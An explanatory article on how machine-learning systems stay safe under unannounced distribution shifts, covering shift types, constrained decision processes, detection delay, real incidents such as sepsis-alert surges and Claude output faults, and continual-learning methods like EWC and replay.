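# Safe behavior under distribution shifts that arrive without announced boundaries

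## What an unannounced shift is

A distribution shift is a change in the process that produces the data a machine-learning system works on. Developers train a system on data from one period and setting, and most training methods assume that later data will come from the same source. This assumption often fails because cities resurface roads, sensors age, and customers change their habits, while the system keeps applying what it learned before. A regime is a period in which the data-producing process and the consequences of actions stay the same, and a change point is the moment when one regime gives way to another. A shift is unannounced when the system receives no signal of it other than its ordinary data.

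Whether a policy is safe depends on the regime it operates in as well as on the policy itself. Suppose a delivery robot has learned to cross city roads, including how early to brake for a car, and the city then lays a new surface with less grip. On level ground, a vehicle moving at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tire and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If friction halves, the braking distance doubles. The robot's software is the same and the cars behave as before, but if the robot brakes at a point that used to leave a comfortable margin, it now stops in the lane. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test worlds for learning agents, contains a simpler case. An agent must reach its goal over a bridge across a lava lake, and the bridge moves by one cell between training and test, so a route that was safe in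 training can now run through lava.

Amodei and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that systems facing unfamiliar data may perform badly and "wrongly assume that their performance is good".

A shift is harder to handle when nobody announces it. An operator who knows that a crew will resurface a road on Monday can keep their robot away, test its brakes and reopen the route at low speed. Without that notice, someone or something has to infer the change from data that may look much like last week's, while the robot keeps crossing the road. Research on continual learning (learning from a stream of data whose source changes) often assumes notice is given, because marked boundaries between tasks make experiments easier to control. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) lists several meanings of "task agnostic": the learner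 may not know which task it faces during training, or during testing; it may not be told when the task switches; or there may be no separate tasks at all. In an unannounced shift, the learner is never told of the switch, and if the change is gradual enough, there is no single moment to announce.

### Changes in inputs, in labels and in the relation between them

A system observes x and tries to predict an outcome y. The joint distribution p(x, y) can be factored as p(x) · p(y|x) or as p(y) · p(x|y). In the usual kinds of shift, one factor in a product changes while the other stays fixed.

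In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. A pedestrian appears with different contrast and brightness, but the correct label is still "pedestrian". The model may get it wrong because it learned the relation between image and object only from daytime examples.

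In a label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes, p(y), change while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, p(x|y), stays the same. Lipton and colleagues, in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), use the example of a pneumonia outbreak. The disease produces the same symptoms as before, but more people have it, so a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia. Suppose that 1% of patients have pneumonia, that 80% of those patients cough, and that 10% of everyone else coughs too. A patient with a cough then has about a 7.5% chance of having pneumonia. If the outbreak raises the share of patients with pneumonia to 10%, that chance rises to about 47%. A diagnostic model that still uses the old figure underestimates the risk by a factor of about six.

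The third kind, concept shift, changes the relation itself: p(y|x) moves. *When to Retrain* (2026), a study of when to update deployed models, mentions fraud patterns that change overnight. A purchase of a given size, at a given shop and hour, pointed to an honest customer yesterday and points to a thief today. (Terminology is loose here. *When to Retrain* reserves "concept drift" for changes in p(y|x), while *The Window Dilemma* (2026) applies it to any change in the data-generating process.)

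The robot's new road surface is mainly a concept shift. Let x be what the robot's cameras and range sensors register at the curb, and y whether the crossing is unsafe. The same x is now followed by an unsafe crossing more often. If the fresh asphalt also looks darker, p(x) changes as well, a combination that Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, calls domain shift. The change in p(x) would help the operator, who could at least see it in the sensor readings.

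The evidence of a shift depends on which factor has changed. New inputs are visible in the input data alone. A change in p(y|x) typically takes labeled data to detect, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), and for the robot a label is someone's judgment of how a crossing went. If a developer assumes covariate shift, they can estimate performance in the new regime by reweighting old training examples by the ratio of new to old input frequencies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argues that nobody can test this assumption while the outcomes are unobserved, so a system that relies on it can fail silently.

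### How a shift unfolds in time

The width of a shift is the distance between its start and its end, and a sudden shift has a width of zero. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives consumer behavior at the onset of COVID-19, equipment failure and unforeseen weather as examples of sudden shifts. In the robot's case, the sudden shift is the work of the overnight paving crew.

A gradual shift has a positive width, as when shoppers' preferences change over weeks or the tread on the robot's tires wears down. Some researchers distinguish two forms. In one, the old and new conditions coexist for a while as the new one becomes more common, as when the city repaves the robot's streets one at a time. In the other, a single condition passes through intermediate stages, as the tire tread does. In both forms, the risk rises gradually and no day looks very different from the day before.

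Recurring shifts bring back conditions the system has met before. Public transport fills differently on workdays and weekends, and frost returns to the robot's roads every winter. It matters whether the system still has the behavior that suited those conditions, because neural networks tend to lose old behavior when they learn something new.

Shifts also differ in origin. Tomashevskiy's survey distinguishes external changes from those the learning agent causes, and allows for mixtures of the two. Resurfacing is an external change. If pedestrians discover that the robot always yields and start stepping out in front of it, the robot has helped cause the shift, and updating its behavior may cause another.

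### Decision processes and safety limits

Unlike a model that only predicts, a system that acts also influences what it will observe next. The standard description of this setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1.

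Reward alone leaves safety out. A constrained Markov decision process adds a safety cost c and a cost limit d, and admits only policies for which

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a world with several regimes. Its definition keeps the states and actions fixed and lets everything else differ between regimes.

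| Element | For the delivery robot | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| States | Positions and speeds of the robot and nearby traffic | No |
| Actions | Wait, go, brake, choose a speed | No |
| Transitions | Where robot and cars will be a moment later | Yes: a new road surface |
| Reward | Parcels delivered on time | Yes: customers pay more for speed |
| Safety cost | 1 for an unsafe crossing, otherwise 0 | Yes: a school opens and wider margins become necessary |
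| Cost limit | How much cost the operator tolerates | Yes: the city tightens its permit |

The two fixed rows are a modeling choice. Tomashevskiy notes in a survey that every element could in general vary over time, but knows of no work on that full case. The choice excludes less than it seems to. For example, when Coursey and colleagues removed a leg from a simulated robot, the commands for that leg stayed in the action set but no longer had any effect, so the change was in the transitions.

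The table also shows how a safe policy can become unsafe. Resurfacing alters only the transitions. The definition of an unsafe crossing and the limit stay the same, but the old policy now reaches costly states more often. Coursey and colleagues observed this in simulated robots whose bodies changed at fixed intervals under a constant speed limit. All three learning methods whose costs they compared broke the limit more often at the start of a new task. Their setting was comparatively easy because the changes were large and the agent was assumed to know when each one happened. They left open how imperfect detection would affect the results.

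A shift is worse when it makes the safety constraint itself outdated. Designers usually fix safety constraints before deployment, as *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, and after a shift, obeying a constraint can fail to prevent the danger it was meant to prevent. Tomashevskiy's survey gives the example of a 40-mile-an-hour limit for an autonomous car, which may suit the roads where engineers tested the car but be dangerous off-road or on a highway where everyone else drives faster. Similarly, the robot might have a rule never to start crossing when a car is within 30 meters, a limit based on the old braking distance. On the new surface, it could obey that rule every time and still be unsafe, so a count of rule violations would not reveal the danger.

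A hard constraint must hold at every step, whereas the inequality above limits only an expected total, which can stay within its limit despite several bad days close together.

### The undetected window

The robot in this example makes 1,000 road crossings a day. On the old surface, 0.1% of them are unsafe, or one a day. The new surface raises the rate to 1%, or ten a day, so each day that nobody notices the change adds about nine unsafe crossings. Starship Technologies reported in *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026) that its fleet of more than 3,000 robots makes more than 125,000 crossings a day, or roughly 42 each, so the example's robot does the work of about two dozen real ones. If the robots in the fleet all run the same software, they would all make the same mistake.

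The time from the shift until the system or a person detects it is the undetected window, and its length is the detection delay. If the added risk is constant, the expected harm in the window is

harm = exposure per day × added risk per action × delay in days.

For the robot, that is 1,000 × 0.009 × the delay in days. A delay of two days means 18 extra unsafe crossings, and ten days means 90. When the risk rises gradually, the extra crossings have to be added up day by day. If the rate climbs evenly from 0.1% to 1% over 30 days and someone notices on the last day, the total is about 135, half of what a sudden jump on the first day would have caused. Gradual shifts do less harm per day, but they may also take longer to notice.

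Factory quality control has used this reasoning for decades. The cost model that Lorenzen and Vance published in 1986, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) extends, assigns one hourly quality cost to a process that is in control and another to a process that is out of control. (A CUSUM chart keeps a running total that signals when a process has changed.) Multiplying the difference between those costs by the hours until discovery gives the robot's formula in monetary terms. The model also includes the time needed to find and remove the cause, because harm continues after the alarm, and the expense of searching for a cause when there is none.

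Long-run averages are a poor guide to safety after a shift. Suppose the operator's limit is 0.2% unsafe crossings averaged over a year, twice the robot's normal rate. That allows 365 extra unsafe crossings, so the robot could run at ten times its normal risk for 40 days, return to its normal rate, and still comply. In *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) argues that a policy can become unsafe after a shift before its long-run performance drops noticeably, because the agent keeps acting as the old conditions required. On this view, an agent that would eventually adapt is still unsafe if it doesn't recover safe behavior soon enough.

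The formula's three factors give three ways to reduce the harm: detecting the shift sooner, acting less, and lowering the risk of each action. Detecting the shift sooner is the obvious option, though a more sensitive detector generally raises more false alarms.

Acting less often does not always reduce the harm done before a shift is detected. If detection depends on the calendar, as with a weekly inspection, halving the number of crossings halves the harm. But a detector that learns from the crossings themselves may need a certain number of them, however long they take. If it needs 2,000, it sounds the alarm after two days at 1,000 crossings a day, or after four days at 500 a day. In both cases, the robot has made 18 extra unsafe crossings by then. The slower schedule helps only if the extra days give a person time to notice the shift first.

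Lowering the risk of each action avoids that trap, and it can help before anyone knows what has changed. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so on a surface with half the grip, the robot can keep its old braking distance by driving about 29% slower, although it then spends longer in the lane.

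## What goes wrong before a shift is discovered

Coursey and colleagues knew when each of their simulated robots changed because they made the changes themselves. Outside the laboratory, people have to work out afterwards how long a shift went undetected, using logs, complaints and accounts, and the hardest part is often establishing when it began. Usable records exist for a hospital alert system, a family of language models, a home-buying business and an advertising tool. In all four cases, nurses, customers or financial results did more to reveal the problem than any automatic alarm. The sample is probably biased, because a company that catches a fault within an hour has little reason to publish a report about it.

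### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient from 0 to 100. The score is the percentage chance that the patient will develop sepsis within six hours, according to Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital committee responsible for such models, in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. On Michigan's wards, a score of 6 set off an alert.

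Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They applied Michigan's threshold everywhere and counted at most one alert per patient per day. COVID-19 reached the health systems on different dates, so the researchers aligned the records by each system's first case and compared the week starting three weeks before it with the week starting three weeks after. The share of patients triggering an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, after hospitals canceled elective surgery.

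The weekly figures show how the change built up:

| Start of week, in days from the first case | Patients | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | 10,189 | 894 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |
| 35 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

In the eight weeks before the first case, the share of patients with alerts stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%, and the number of alerts between 863 and 983 a day. The share left its old range in the week starting on day 7. The number of alerts barely left its own range a week later, because the falling number of patients had offset the rise in the share. Anyone watching only the daily total would have noticed the change a week later. A single hospital's figures would be harder to read than these averages, especially at the smaller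 hospitals, where the share moved less consistently.

Nurses at Michigan noticed the problem first and reported more alerts than they could handle. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization. By then the average share across the 24 hospitals was above 20%. The staff knew about the pandemic, but nobody had told them how it would affect the model, and the shift reached the model unannounced.

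Michigan's experts have described the episode in two ways. Singh signed a letter by Finlayson and colleagues (2021), *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, which called the alerts spurious and argued that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Such a change would be a concept shift. Four months later, Wong and colleagues, again including Singh, were more careful. They had not measured the model's accuracy, and they accepted that the higher share could have a simpler explanation, which was that the remaining patients were sicker on average because elective surgery had been canceled.

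The missing surgery patients cannot explain the whole rise. Even if none of the 3,525 patients who disappeared from the daily count would have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts spread over the remaining 6,634 patients would give a share of about 14%, not 21%. The other 410 alerts a day could have come from newly admitted patients who were seriously ill, a model that was wrong more often, or both. More than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Finding out would require checking how many of the patients with alerts had sepsis in each period.

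This uncertainty makes it hard to judge whether Michigan was right to pause the alerts. The pause spared nurses a useless burden if most alerts were false, but if many were correct, it switched off a warning system while patients were unusually ill. Even correct alerts might have led to the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections.

### Two periods of degraded output from Claude

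Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published accounts of two periods in which Claude's answers got worse. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) covers August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, covers the preceding weeks and mainly concerns Claude Code, a programming tool built on the models. Anthropic's changes caused all of the faults, and neither account describes an injury or a safety violation. But for a business that had built a product on Claude, each fault was close to an unannounced shift, because a component it relied on began to behave differently under the same name.

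In the table below, the days run from each fault's release to its first fix, so they include the time Anthropic needed to diagnose and repair it.

| Fault | Start | First fix | Days | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | September 4 | 30 | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model |
| Wrong settings on one type of chip | August 25, 2025 | September 2 | 8 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
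| Compiler bug | August 25, 2025 | September 4 | 10 | Likely next words sometimes missing from the choice |
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | 34 | Answers that users found less intelligent |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | 15 | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| Instruction to write less | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | 4 | A 3% drop in one evaluation |

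The routing fault of August 5 at first sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer texts. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, and the share of misrouted requests rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour on August 31. The routing also tended to keep a conversation on the same server, so a user who was sent to the wrong one was likely to stay there. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

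A routing fault that affects few tasks can look like ordinary variation. Suppose a tester sends 1,000 tasks through the live service, and Claude normally fails 10% of tasks but fails 30% of misrouted ones. If 0.8% are misrouted, the expected number of failures rises from 100 to 101.6. Chance alone typically moves the count by about nine in either direction, so the tester would almost certainly miss the fault. If 16% are misrouted, the expected number is 132, which would stand out. Most users had no trouble, but a few repeatedly got poor answers, and those few had much better evidence of the fault than the average failure rate could provide.

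Anthropic's evaluations had other weaknesses. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss it. McAllister also blames overreliance on noisy evaluations. Among other remedies, Anthropic planned to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, where routing errors can occur. Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

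The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. Claude chooses each next word by sampling from a list of likely candidates, and a fast approximate method for finding the most likely ones sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for another problem happened to hide these errors. In August 2025, engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and this exposed the deeper bug. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, because the bug depended on circumstances unrelated to the user's question, such as whether debugging tools were on.

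Users were complaining by early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then developers were sharing bad answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic described two of the faults in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), on September 9, 35 days after the routing fault began. It credited detailed user reports with helping to isolate the two faults. Engineers first saw the compiler bug in Haiku 3.5 and later recognized it in complaints about Opus 3.

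The three faults overlapped, which made it harder to match complaints to causes. Complaints surged on August 29 because a change to the traffic had worsened a fault that was more than three weeks old, but the obvious explanation was something new that day. Meanwhile, the other two faults were producing different symptoms on different models and hardware, so the combined reports looked like random deterioration with no single cause.

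Much the same happened in 2026, when at least one of the three faults was live on about 41 of the 47 days between March 4 and April 20. Anthropic restored the higher reasoning effort on April 7, but the deletion of earlier reasoning continued for three more days, so anyone waiting for complaints to stop might have concluded that the fix had failed. Anthropic had begun looking into reports in early March, but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback.

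Tests missed each of these faults for a different reason. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort to avoid long waits, knowing that the lower setting was slightly less capable. It told users in a message inside the product, so they had more notice of this change than of the other five. Most people still kept the new default, and the company eventually reversed it because of complaints.

The deletion bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The software was meant to clear old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it kept doing so at every later turn. The change passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Employees also had difficulty noticing the bug, because many used a different build from the public one, and an unrelated change in how the tool displayed reasoning hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than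 a week to find and confirm the cause after it started looking.

The instruction to write less had gone through several weeks of internal testing. It capped the text between steps at 25 words and most final answers at 100. User complaints led engineers to remove lines from Claude's standing instructions one at a time and run a wider set of evaluations. One of these showed the 3% drop four days after release.

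Some users collected their own systematic evidence. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. The audit found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it toward editing it right away. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic names. Laurenzo could see the shift because the session files recorded what Claude did before it produced an answer.

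### Confident errors, overloaded people and corrupted data

These cases differ in where the harm builds up, and so in who is likely to notice it. Claude's faults mostly led to confident wrong output, and its answers kept their usual form as they became less reliable. Claude Code kept editing files and calling tools after losing its earlier reasoning. Users noticed because they were reading the results. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline the same decline may go unnoticed until several tasks later. The delivery robot on its new road surface also carries on as before, starting each crossing on the same calculation and stopping in the lane.

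Zillow, an American property company, is a more expensive example, although only the end of its timeline is clear. Its Zillow Offers business bought, renovated and resold homes, so it had to forecast resale prices. In October 2021 it stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a renovation backlog and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). About two weeks later, on November 2, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business because home prices had proved far less predictable than expected. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The announcement still blamed capacity for delayed sales, so the October explanation may have been incomplete rather than false.

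A bad home price forecast is discovered only when the home sells or someone revises the estimate. Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021), so it acted on about three new forecasts for each one that a sale tested. After its own financial review revealed the size of the problem, Zillow expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had not yet bought. It had already signed contracts for those homes and would have to buy them even if it made no new offers.

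The sepsis alerts caused a different problem by overloading the people who respond to them. The harm from an extra alert depends on how much time the staff have left. Suppose a remote operator can answer 50 requests for help a day from delivery robots and usually gets 40. A 43% increase brings the number to 57, so seven requests a day go unanswered, even if every request was justified. Waymo's remote staff faced a surge of this kind when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights. Overloaded staff at least notice the problem quickly, which is why Michigan's nurses could report the change without knowing whether the model had become less accurate.

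When hospital staff already ignore most of a model's alerts, the fact that they don't report a further increase is weak evidence that nothing has changed. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the original Epic model with its successor at four health systems, setting the threshold so that each model detected 60% of sepsis cases. Only 7% to 14% of the patients flagged by the original model had sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% for the newer one. More than 100 organizations were still using the original in August 2025.

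A model that learns from corrupted data can keep causing harm long after the original fault has ended. Unity makes video-game software and sells advertising inside games. Briefing.com's *Story Stocks* (2022) explains that Unity's Audience Pinpointer tool uses machine learning to set a bid for each ad request. In Unity's *Q1 2022 Prepared Remarks* (2022), John Riccitiello, then chief executive, told investors in May that the advertising division had started strongly in January but slowed sharply in February and March. He gave two main causes: a platform fault had made the tool less accurate, and part of the training data had lost its value, partly because Unity had taken in bad data from a large customer. The remarks do not give the date when the bad data arrived, and the earliest sign of trouble they mention is falling revenue.

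Unity put the cost at about $110 million for 2022, with roughly 60% in the second quarter, 30% in the third and 10% in the fourth. All of the estimated loss came after the quarter in which the slowdown appeared. Some of it was indirect, since engineers working on the repair had to postpone new products. The repair was also slow because Unity had to rebuild the data, train and improve the models, and then wait for customers to spend more. Revenue growth fell from 36% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, when Unity was still working to steady the business.

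The robot would face the same difficulty if it learned from its own crossings. Suppose dirt on a range sensor makes cars seem five meters nearer than they are, and the operator retrains the robot every night on that day's records. The records then show a crossing that was safe with a car 40 meters away as safe at 35. After ten days, the training data contain 10,000 crossings with false distances, and the robot has learned that smaller gaps are safe. Cleaning the sensor corrects new measurements, but the robot now sets off when a car really is 35 meters away. It will keep doing so until the operator finds and removes the bad records and retrains it.

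## Choosing a learning method with or without task boundaries

The robot with the dirty sensor picked up its dangerous habit because it kept learning after deployment. Its operator could prevent that by switching learning off, but then the robot could not adapt to a new road surface. Developers have three broad options and must choose before knowing which shifts will come.

A frozen model keeps the weights (the numbers that determine a neural network's output) it had when training ended. Its behavior changes only when people replace it, so their earlier tests still apply to the software, even if the roads it drives on have changed. According to van de Ven and colleagues, companies tend to retrain the whole network from scratch at intervals, on all their data, even though this takes a lot of computing. On the new road surface, a frozen robot would keep braking too late until somebody noticed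 and stepped in.

In both task-aware and task-free learning, the network keeps updating its weights during operation. A task-aware network receives a signal when one task ends and the next begins, while a task-free network receives neither the current task nor its boundaries. A "task" in this research is usually a regime, such as one set of images to classify or one robot body to control. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of the signals. A task's identity can guide how the system acts, and a boundary can mark when to protect what it has learned.

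Learned behavior needs protection because training on new data moves the weights away from the values that suited the old data, which causes catastrophic forgetting. Experiments published in 1989 and 1990 found drastic forgetting after only a little new training, although Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out. Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both the old and new tasks when their examples are mixed together, so the cause is not a lack of capacity.

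Some forgetting is temporary. When training on a new task starts, performance on old tasks drops sharply and then partly recovers, which researchers call the stability gap. A developer who tests only at the end of each task would miss the drop, which is dangerous if the system acts while it learns, such as a robot that crosses roads.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the standard example of a method that needs task boundaries. Suppose the delivery robot learns to brake early on frosty roads in winter and then has to learn spring conditions without losing that skill.

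1. At the end of winter, the software saves a copy of the weights, θ*.
2. It collects N examples of a situation x and the action y that the winter policy chose there. From these it estimates how much each weight θᵢ matters:

 Fᵢ ≈ (1/N) · Σₙ (∂ log p(yₙ|xₙ; θ*) / ∂θᵢ)²

 This quantity, the Fisher information, is large if a small change in the weight would strongly change the probability of the robot's winter actions.
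3. In spring, training minimizes the spring loss plus a penalty for moving important weights:

 L(θ) = L_spring(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The number λ sets how strongly the software protects old behavior. At the end of spring, the software saves the weights again and adds a second penalty to protect the spring skills.

Suppose one weight has a winter value of 0 and the spring data alone would move it to 1, with a loss of ½(θ − 1)². With the penalty, it settles at 1/(1 + λF), so it moves 10% of the way if λF is 9 and 80% if λF is 0.25. The robot therefore learns spring driving mainly with weights that had little effect on winter driving.

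*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (Adel, 2025) describes the general principle that the probability distribution over the weights after one task becomes the starting assumption for the next. The EWC penalty corresponds to a starting assumption in which each weight has a bell curve, centered on the saved value and narrow where F is large.

The first two steps require knowing when the boundary falls. The software has to save the weights after they have adapted to winter but before they adapt to spring, and it has to collect its examples while the roads are still frosty. In the version that Coursey and colleagues tested, the examples come from the last episode before the change.

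Now suppose the boundary signal arrives ten days late. By then the robot has made 10,000 crossings on dry roads, and its weights have changed to fit them. The saved copy mostly reflects spring behavior, and F measures which weights matter for dry roads. EWC therefore protects the wrong behavior, and when frost returns the robot brakes too late. If the signal never arrives, the software saves nothing from winter. Any penalties from earlier seasons stay in force, so the robot may retain its autumn behavior better than its winter behavior.

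A false boundary does slower damage. If the software declares one in the middle of winter, it saves nearly the same weights twice and adds the same penalty again. After ten false boundaries, the important weight's λF has risen from 9 to 99, and the weight can move only 1% of the way to its new value. The unimportant weight's λF has risen from 0.25 to 2.75, so it moves 27% of the way instead of 80%. The robot becomes slow to learn anything, including how to brake on a new surface. Declaring a boundary too early can also protect half-learned behavior, whether or not that behavior is safe.

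Methods that rely on task boundaries can instead consolidate after every training step. Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018) found in *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes* that this takes too much computation for most of these methods, but they got two to run this way, including a version of EWC that keeps a single running estimate of F.

### How task-free methods replace the boundary

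Researchers developed several alternatives between 2018 and 2020, mostly on small image datasets. The scores are outdated, but the mechanisms are still worth knowing because each depends on something that may fail on a road.

Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars (2018), in *Task-Free Continual Learning*, used the training loss to decide when to consolidate. Their method tracks the mean and variance of the loss over a sliding window. When both fall below set thresholds, the loss is taken to have reached a plateau, a sign that the network has learned the current data, and the method updates its estimates of which weights matter. It looks for another plateau only after the mean loss has risen more than one standard deviation above its level on the last one. It also stores up to 100 of the examples with the highest loss and trains on them again, since a few consecutive examples are rarely representative.

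The method improved performance in every test, both in recognizing actors' faces in television series and in teaching a small robot to avoid collisions. The robot's task was easier than it might seem because, as Meinert and colleagues note, it learned by imitating an expert controller and not from rewards. The method also depends on periods when the loss is stable. If frost lasts three days and the loss never settles, the software protects nothing it learned on those days.

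Bayesian Gradient Descent, the method of Zeno and colleagues, does without any such moment. It stores two numbers for each weight, a mean μ and an uncertainty σ, and updates both with every batch of data. The mean changes by

μᵢ ← μᵢ − η · σᵢ² · E[∂L/∂θᵢ],

where η is a learning rate and E is an average over weights drawn from the current distribution. For the same gradient, a weight with σ = 0.06 takes a step 100 times as large as one with σ = 0.006. The uncertainty shrinks where the loss curves upward around the current value, which is typical of a weight that matters for the current task. Important weights thus become stiff by themselves, while unimportant ones stay free to learn.

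One test used handwritten digits with the pixels shuffled differently for each task. The method matched two others that were given the task boundaries, and its average accuracy stayed high when one task faded gradually into the next. A harder test required a network to learn the ten digits in pairs and then tell all ten apart. The method scored about 20% on this test, as did the methods that used boundaries, while a network trained on all the digits together reached 97.5%.

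Exact Bayesian updating gives the same result whatever order the data arrive in, so a year of crossings on the old surface outweighs a week on the new one. This helps while the old lessons remain true but slows correction after a concept shift.

Another approach is to add capacity. Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, built a system called CN-DPM from a growing set of small networks, or experts. Each expert has a classifier and a second model that estimates how probable an input is. For each new example, the score of an expert k is

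Nₖ · p(y|x, k) · p(x|k),

where Nₖ is the number of examples assigned to it so far. The software compares these scores with that of an untrained expert, in which a constant α takes the place of Nₖ. If the untrained expert wins, the example goes into a short-term memory. Once the memory is full, at 500 or 1,000 examples, the software stops taking in data, trains a new expert on the contents and adds it to the set.

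On a set of 100 image classes split into 20 tasks, the experts' average accuracy barely fell, from 55.4% when each had just finished its task to 55.2% at the end. But the system picked the right expert for only 31% of the images, so its overall accuracy was about 20%, still twice that of a simple replay method. α was also set so that the system would create as many experts as there were tasks, which is impossible for a robot whose future regimes are unknown.

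Choosing the right expert is an even bigger obstacle on the new road surface. When the robot has to decide, it doesn't yet know the outcome y, so it can weigh the experts only by Nₖ · p(x|k). If the new surface looks like the old one, p(x|k) is the same for both experts and only the counts matter. If the old expert has 365,000 crossings from a year on the old surface and a new expert has 500, the new one gets a weight of about 0.14%. The software might not even create a new expert, since 99 out of 100 crossings on the new surface still end safely, much as the old expert predicts.

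Replay is simpler. The software keeps a memory of past examples and mixes them with new ones in each update. In reservoir sampling, a common version, every example seen so far has the same chance of being in the memory. If the robot stores 1,000 of the year's 365,000 crossings, and 30 days had frost, the memory holds about 82 frosty crossings. That may be enough to preserve the robot's winter braking without any signal that winter has ended.

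However, replay also trains the robot on data that is no longer accurate. On the first day after resurfacing, nearly all stored crossings come from the old surface. If half of each training batch comes from memory, and the two surfaces look alike to the sensors, the robot learns a risk of about 0.55% per crossing when the true risk is 1%. CLEAR, a replay method for reinforcement learning that needs no task boundaries, kept its old abilities and learned a new task about as quickly late in training as early on. But as Meinert and colleagues mention, the experiments did not test what happens when old behavior becomes invalid.

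### Blurred boundaries in 2026

Newer methods handle missing boundaries much better, at least for images. In *Is Prompt Selection Necessary for Task-Free Online Continual Learning?*, Park, Lee and Lee (2026) used a stream of photographs in which half of the classes each appeared in only one task and the rest appeared in more than one. The network saw each photograph once and received no signal when the task changed. Their method, SinglePrompt, keeps a large pretrained network frozen and trains only a classifier and a prompt, which is a small set of extra vectors fed into the network's first layers.

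The table shows the final accuracy on 100 classes for different numbers of stored examples, averaged over five random seeds. Park and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from an earlier paper.

| Method | None stored | 500 stored | 2,000 stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary continued training | 10.4% | – | – |
| EWC | 52.8% | – | – |
| Experience replay | – | 60.7% | 71.8% |
| MISA, the previous best | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
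| SinglePrompt | 87.5% | 85.6% | 88.3% |

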